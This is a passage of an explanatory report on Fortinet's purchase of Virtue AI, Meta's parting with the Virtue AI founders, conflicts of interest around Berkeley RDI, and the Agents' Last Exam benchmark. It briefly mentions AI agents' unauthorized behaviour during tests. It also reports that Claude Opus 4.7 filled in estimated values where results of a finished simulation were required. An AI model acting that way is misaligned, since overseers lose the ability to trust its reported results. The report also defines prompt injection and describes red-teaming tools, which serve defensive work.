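The announcement did not mention Song or Guestrin. Song's absence is not surprising, since the notice was about management and she had been a board director with no executive job. It does not establish whether she kept her board seat after joining Meta. Axios did not name Guestrin, the chief scientist, among the founders going to Meta. He may have stayed with Virtue AI, but there is no public confirmation that he did, or that he later moved to Fortinet.

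### The sale to Fortinet

Fortinet announced on Monday, August 17, that it had acquired Virtue AI. Pipeline reprinted the announcement as *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI for Continuous AI Protection*. Kerravala (2026), in *Fortinet's Virtue AI acquisition rebalances the agentic AI security equation*, instead wrote that Fortinet intended to acquire the company.

Fortinet had introduced FortiAIGate earlier in the year to protect language models against attacks such as prompt injection, where hostile instructions hidden in a text take control of the model. Virtue AI gave Fortinet tools for AI agents and for testing systems before launch. The announcement lists most of the technology Virtue AI sold, including automated red teaming and guardrails. Fortinet planned to combine this technology with FortiAIGate and with threat information from its research group, FortiGuard Labs.

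Kerravala gives the best argument for the purchase. Companies usually test software before they deploy it and then review it periodically. An AI agent can change between reviews when its model is updated, someone connects a new tool, or a business team gives it more authority. An agent that only answered questions in the spring may be issuing payments by the fall. Companies that use agents therefore need to repeat their tests whenever something changes, and Virtue AI had automated that work.

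There was also a commercial reason. The announcement cites the research firm Gartner's forecast that spending on products for securing AI will rise from $2.8 billion in 2026 to $16.4 billion in 2030, roughly 56% a year. Forecasts for such a young market are little more than educated guesses, but this one helps explain why a firewall company would want to enter it early.

The weakness of the purchase is that automated tests still need people to invent new attacks. A team of specialists had spent thousands of hours on the research behind Virtue AI's simulated environments. Fortinet acquired the results of such work without Li, Koyejo or the other staff who had gone to Meta, though its own security researchers may be able to take over. Fortinet did not mention employees in its announcement or say whether customers could keep buying Virtue AI's products separately.

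Fortinet did not disclose the price and called the amount "immaterial" to its business, a detail Kovacs also reported in *Fortinet Acquires AI Security Company Virtue AI*. Fortinet is so much larger than Virtue AI that the sale could have been either a rescue at a low price or a reasonable return for investors. Fortinet (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $2.08 billion. A price of $30 million, enough to repay everything the investors had put in, would have been about 1.4% of that quarter's revenue. Even $100 million would have been little more than 1% of the revenue Fortinet expected for the year.

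Those results, published in November, show AI security becoming more prominent in Fortinet's business, but their list of recent highlights does not mention Virtue AI. The list includes a new service that adds AI-specific inspection and guardrails to Fortinet's firewalls, and a partnership with Oracle that uses FortiAIGate to protect AI applications and agents. Both are close to what Virtue AI did, and Fortinet may have used Virtue AI's technology in either, though it has not confirmed this. Fortinet had bought the company less than three months earlier, which is a short time for merging their software.

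### The end of the arrangement at Meta

On October 2, the news site Semafor reported that Meta was letting go of the employees it had hired from Virtue AI. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, attributed the decision to clashing work styles. "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned," Stone said. Gold writes that the employees left four months after joining in June, but Semafor's report came 99 days, or just over three months, after the first report of the hiring.

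The article's headline could mislead readers who didn't know about the August sale. Meta was parting with a group of people, while Fortinet had already owned the company Virtue AI for more than six weeks. The sale also meant the group no longer had an independent startup to return to.

Stone's explanation is vague and gives only the employer's side. "Work styles" could refer to disagreements over research freedom, the pace of product releases or who reported to whom. Leiphone reported that the team had worried beforehand about its independence and its influence on core products, which is one possible source of the disagreement. But that article appeared in July, when the arrangement was only weeks old, so it isn't evidence of what went wrong later.

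The departures alone do not show that Meta is retreating from AI safety. A better test would be whether Meta replaced the people who left or gave their work to others, and it has not announced either. Gold sees a company still working out its strategy as calls for regulation grow in Washington. *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026), a report for the Korean news site iNews24, adds that Mark Zuckerberg has argued that AI developers, not outside regulators, should decide how fast to proceed. Stone maintained that Meta Superintelligence Labs was still focused on safety, alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and the risks of the most advanced models.

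The financial consequences for the group are also unknown. Large technology companies often pay senior recruits mainly in shares that vest over several years, so someone who leaves after three months may lose most of that package unless the contract covers early dismissal.

It is also uncertain what happened to each founder. Gold describes the departing group as the employees Meta had hired from Virtue AI, which would naturally include Li, Song and Koyejo. But Stone names no one in the quoted remarks, and a founder could have resigned, negotiated an exit or stayed on in another role.

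The day after Semafor's report, 전 described Song as a Berkeley professor and co-director of Berkeley RDI. This was probably background, not news of a return to full-time university work. No new company or job appears to have been announced for Song or Li by early December, and Koyejo's position since October is also unconfirmed.

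## How are the companies tied to Berkeley RDI, and what conflicts could arise?

Dawn Song is the main link between Berkeley RDI and the two companies, and the other ties are much weaker. Her link does not mean the center owned or ran either company.

### What the center does and who pays for it

RDI was still new in February 2022, when the Algorand Foundation (2022) announced its support for the center's courses on blockchain and decentralized finance (financial services that run on smart contracts). RDI had already taught an online course on the subject to thousands of students from more than 30 countries. It also ran a startup accelerator, the Berkeley Blockchain Xcelerator, which took no shares in the companies it helped. The Algorand blockchain competes with the Oasis Network, so the center was willing to work with a rival of Song's own project.

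Song directs RDI with Christine Parlour, whose field is finance. Berkeley RDI's 2025 presentation for potential sponsors, *The 3rd Annual Summit on Decentralization and AI*, reports 18 faculty members and describes the center's mission as advancing "decentralized intelligence" and a responsible digital economy.

The center has since put much of its effort into AI agents. Its online courses on agents have attracted more than 40,000 learners, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Summit*. It also runs AgentX–AgentBeats, a competition in which some teams build tests for agents and others build agents to take them. The accelerator is still running, and Berkeley RDI announced a new group of startups in the May 20 issue of its *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026).

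RDI's largest event is the Agentic AI Summit, which grew from about 2,000 people in 2025 to about 5,000 in August 2026. *You cannot send an AI agent to jail* (Sadki, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 companies and 250 universities sent people to the 2026 summit.

Companies support Berkeley research through gifts, sponsored projects and industry membership programs, according to the Berkeley Corporate Engagement Network's *A community of UC Berkeley professionals who engage with industry partners*. Under a sponsored agreement, a company pays for a particular project and may get rights to the results, while a gift normally carries no such rights. A job advertisement for RDI on Academic Keys lists answering questions about gift processing among the duties, so the center receives gifts.

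Events also bring in money. The 2025 presentation offered sponsors publicity, their own meeting space and an invitation-only reception with speakers and industry leaders. The PyTorch Foundation's *AgenticAI Summit 2026* announced that the foundation, which supports widely used AI software, was a Gold Sponsor and that its chief technology officer would lead a workshop. Early tickets cost $199 for students and $299 for others, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) of May 6. If 4,000 people paid $299, ticket sales would total about $1.2 million, but the actual figure is not public.

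A second organization, the Responsible Decentralized Intelligence Foundation (RDI Foundation), co-hosts the summit. Payments to it may not pass through the university. It is unclear who controls the foundation or how it shares money with the campus center.

### The ties to Oasis Labs and Virtue AI

Berkeley researchers wrote papers with both companies, including the Ekiden paper in 2018, before RDI existed, and the DecodingTrust-Agent Platform paper in May 2026. These papers tie the companies to Song and her colleagues but do not show that RDI itself had a part in either business.

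No payment to RDI from Oasis Labs, the Oasis Protocol Foundation or Virtue AI has been confirmed, nor has Virtue AI's participation in RDI's accelerator. Oasis Labs is older than RDI, so the center cannot have helped start it.

Oasis had a link to Blockchain at Berkeley, a student club that is not part of RDI. The club was one of more than 20 founding members of the Oasis network's university program, which was meant to get students to build applications and help govern the network, according to Modern Consensus' *Top universities join Oasis network*.

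Some speakers at the 2026 summit had business connections to Song's companies. Arvind Jain runs Glean, a Virtue AI customer. Martin Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose cryptocurrency fund led the 2018 Oasis token sale. Other speakers came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which Virtue AI also named as customers. These connections are weak evidence of favoritism, because the summit had around 200 speakers and the organizers of any large AI conference would want people from those companies.

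Virtue AI also organized its own conference in San Francisco in 2026. Researchers from Berkeley, Stanford and Illinois were to appear alongside staff from NVIDIA, ServiceNow and Glean, according to TechIntelPro's *virtue ai announces ctrlai conference on agent security trust*. Academic reputation helped the company attract business, whether or not the universities had any formal role.

### What an Osage investment means

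A university usually owns inventions that its employees make with its resources. When a startup licenses one, the university may receive shares in the startup and a "participation right", which lets it buy more shares when the startup next raises money.

A university that owns 5% of a startup raising $10 million would have to invest $500,000 to keep its share from shrinking. A partner at Osage University Partners told Xconomy in 2013 that most universities lack the available cash or the expertise to make such investments (*Osage University Partners Expanding Its Novel Venture Firm Model*).

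Osage, one of Virtue AI's investors, built its business on those unused rights. A university transfers its participation right to Osage, which invests its own fund's money and pays the university part of any profit. Osage University Partners' *Overview for Academic Institutions* (2024) recommends that universities ask for the right to buy up to 10% of the shares in each funding round, on the same terms as other investors. If a university had held such a right when Virtue AI raised $30 million, Osage could have used it to invest up to $3 million. The amount Osage invested is not public.

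Universities that are Osage's "core partners" transfer their rights in advance for the life of a fund. They receive some profit just for joining, plus more if their startups do well. "Associate partners" decide case by case whether to transfer their rights, and receive only the share of profit that depends on performance. The University of Pittsburgh decides case by case, according to the Pitt Chronicle's *University Partners with Osage to Fund Startups*. Either kind of partner can also choose to put up half the money itself.

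Osage invests only in startups that commercialize university research, according to the MIT Technology Licensing Office's *Osage University Partners*. Its investment in Virtue AI therefore suggests that the company used university research, but does not prove that it held a license. Osage can invest in a startup from a university with which it has no signed agreement. The founders also came from several universities, so any license may have come from a university other than Berkeley.

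The arrangement could create a conflict of interest for a university as well as for a professor. Universities are supposed to check whether a professor's company affects that professor's research, but a university that expects a share of Osage's profits has a small financial reason to want the company to succeed. It is unconfirmed whether Berkeley stood to gain from Virtue AI in this way.

### The university's rules

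The University of California's policy on outside work, APM-025, limits how much time professors can spend on their companies. Under the version that took effect in 2014, a professor with a nine-month appointment may spend up to 39 days on outside professional work during the academic year. The limit for year-round appointments is 48 days. Later amendments may have changed some details.

Under the policy, a professor needs advance approval to become an executive or manager of an outside company, or to take a salaried job there. Consulting and serving on a board normally require only an annual report, though the time still counts toward the limit. Song's seat on the board of Virtue AI, which she founded, would therefore normally have required only a report. She would have needed approval to be chief executive of Oasis Labs. The university does not routinely publish such approvals.

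California requires professors who lead research to disclose their financial interests in a company that funds it, and the university then reviews any conflict. If Oasis Labs had funded a project in Song's laboratory, for example, she would have had to report her stake. The requirement is less useful when a company doesn't fund the research but could still gain or lose from the results.

A full-time job at Meta raises a conflict of commitment more directly. The 39-day limit is less than eight working weeks, so a professor could not do such a job throughout the academic year without taking leave or giving up part of the university appointment. Song's case is less clear because she joined in late June. If she left in early October, much of her time at Meta fell in the summer, when professors with nine-month appointments have more freedom to work elsewhere. She would still have needed approval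 for the salaried job.

Song kept her position at the center when she joined Meta. In August, Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) described her as a Berkeley professor, co-director of RDI and a Meta vice president. There appears to be no public announcement that she took leave. Parlour or the deputy director may have taken over some of her work, but this is also unconfirmed.

That issue of the newsletter is a small example of how the roles can overlap. One item reported favorably on Muse Glimmer, a new Meta model, without mentioning that RDI's co-director worked for Meta. Her Meta title appeared elsewhere in the issue. Another item presented her comments on AI agents' unauthorized behavior during tests as the views of "Prof." Song and RDI, although by then she was also an executive at a company that builds such agents.

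### A test case: Agents' Last Exam

In June 2026, RDI released a benchmark that ranked models from several AI companies, including some that Virtue AI had named as customers. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) was designed to measure whether AI agents can do professional work that takes people days or weeks. Song is listed last among its several hundred authors and was on the core team that organized the project.

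The benchmark contains 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, including manufacturing, medicine, law and film production. More than 300 practitioners contributed projects they had already completed at work. Reviewers checked each submission, engineers turned it into a computer environment with the necessary software, and a committee of experts tested whether the reference answer and scoring were sound.

In one task, an agent must simulate how molten plastic fills a mold. It opens an existing project in specialist software, enters the settings, runs the simulation and saves the resulting pressures, times and weights. A grading program gives no credit if the results file is missing or unreadable. Otherwise, it checks whether each number is within 1% of a hidden reference value. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 set up the project correctly but estimated some values instead of taking them from a finished simulation,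 and scored 0.476 out of 1.

Sun and colleagues ran agents on 152 public tasks. A "pass" means full credit, so the mold simulation counts as a failure. The October version of the paper includes these pass rates, in percent:

| Agent software | Model | All public tasks | Hardest 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| ALE-Claw | GPT-5.5 | 23.0 | 2.6 |
| Claude Code | Claude Fable 5 | 22.0 | 0.0 |
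| Cursor | Composer 2.5 | 20.4 | 0.0 |
| Cursor | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.4 | 2.6 |
| Droid | GPT-5.5 | 19.1 | 2.6 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.2 | 0.0 |
| Grok CLI | Grok 4.3 | 6.6 | 0.0 |

A score of 2.6% on the hardest tasks means the agent passed one of them. Sun and colleagues attributed about three quarters of Opus 4.7's failures in Claude Code to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents often wrote improvised scripts instead of using the professional software the task called for.

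Newer models do much better. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached 38.2% on the first version of the benchmark. By late November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 45.9% on a revised set of 122 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. The scores are not directly comparable because the task sets differ.

The Tianqiao & Chrissy Chen Institute, Snorkel AI and UniPat AI supported the work with money or credits. Snorkel AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models, also publishes the leaderboard, and two members of the core team worked there. Sun and colleagues disclosed the support and the two employees' affiliations.

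They disclosed less about Song's interests. The paper lists her only under Berkeley, and its funding statement does not mention Virtue AI. A month earlier, she had listed Virtue AI as an affiliation on the paper about testing agents in imitation software. Researchers often list only the institution where they did the work, and Virtue AI may have had no part in this benchmark, which could explain the difference. Still, readers comparing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models would reasonably want to know that one of the project's leaders had co-founded a company with all three as customers. Gold reports that Virtue AI had also done work for NIST, the US government's standards agency.

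Song joined Meta about three weeks after the paper came out. She was probably already discussing the job when it appeared, although it is not public when talks began. In an interview days before she joined, she promoted the idea behind the benchmark, that agents should do "economically valuable" work (Chow, 2026, *Meta's new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*). The paper's main results include no Meta models, so there was no Meta score to inflate. Meta's Muse Wonder came eighth on the November leaderboard, which gives little sign of special treatment.

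The scoring method also makes favoritism harder. Programs check most answers against hidden references, and the organizers plan to replace the public tasks about every six months. But people still choose the tasks and the software that runs each model. Opus 4.7 passed 20.4% of tasks in Cursor but only 13.2% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. Someone who wanted to make Anthropic look weak could have published only the lower figure, but Sun and colleagues published both.

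Nothing in the results shows that Song's business interests influenced them, but readers had to learn about those interests elsewhere, which is a weakness. One sentence in the paper could have covered Virtue AI's customers, and a later version could have added her job at Meta.

### Are such ties worth the risk?

There is a good case for letting professors start companies. Security research is more useful when researchers know how businesses use AI and where it fails. Few university labs could have afforded the specialist labor behind the May paper on agent security. Companies can also put research into practice. ServiceNow runs one of Virtue AI's guardrails, and the ideas in the Ekiden paper became part of a working blockchain.

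Industry money also pays for experiments. Running Claude Fable 5 on the public tasks of Agents' Last Exam cost roughly $2,400 in model fees, and Sun and colleagues tested more than two dozen combinations of models and software. Without outside support, a university group might have tested only a few cheap models. The practitioners who supplied the tasks were just as important, because academics could not easily have invented realistic work in 55 fields.

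The ties can also distort research without anyone intending it. Agent security is an important subject, but a professor whose company sells it has a reason to choose it over problems that nobody will pay to solve. Conclusions can also favor the company, as when the May paper listed outside guardrails, which Virtue AI sold, among the remedies. The experiments support that finding, and it may well be right, but it would be more persuasive from a team with no financial interest in it.

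The choice of what to test can also introduce bias. Bo Li's group left VirtueGuard out of the Poly-Guard study, which avoided having researchers grade their own company's product. But the study then made competitors' failures public without showing how VirtueGuard performed on the same test. Having an independent group test VirtueGuard would have solved both problems.

Students have the most to lose from a badly managed conflict. A doctoral student depends on a professor for funding, recommendations and approval of the dissertation, so it can be hard to refuse work that mainly benefits the professor's company. Working with a startup can also be very good for a student, as it was for Noah Johnson, who went on from his doctoral studies to co-found two companies with Song. A second supervisor with no stake in the company can help a student judge whether the work would benefit them, and refuse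 it if not.
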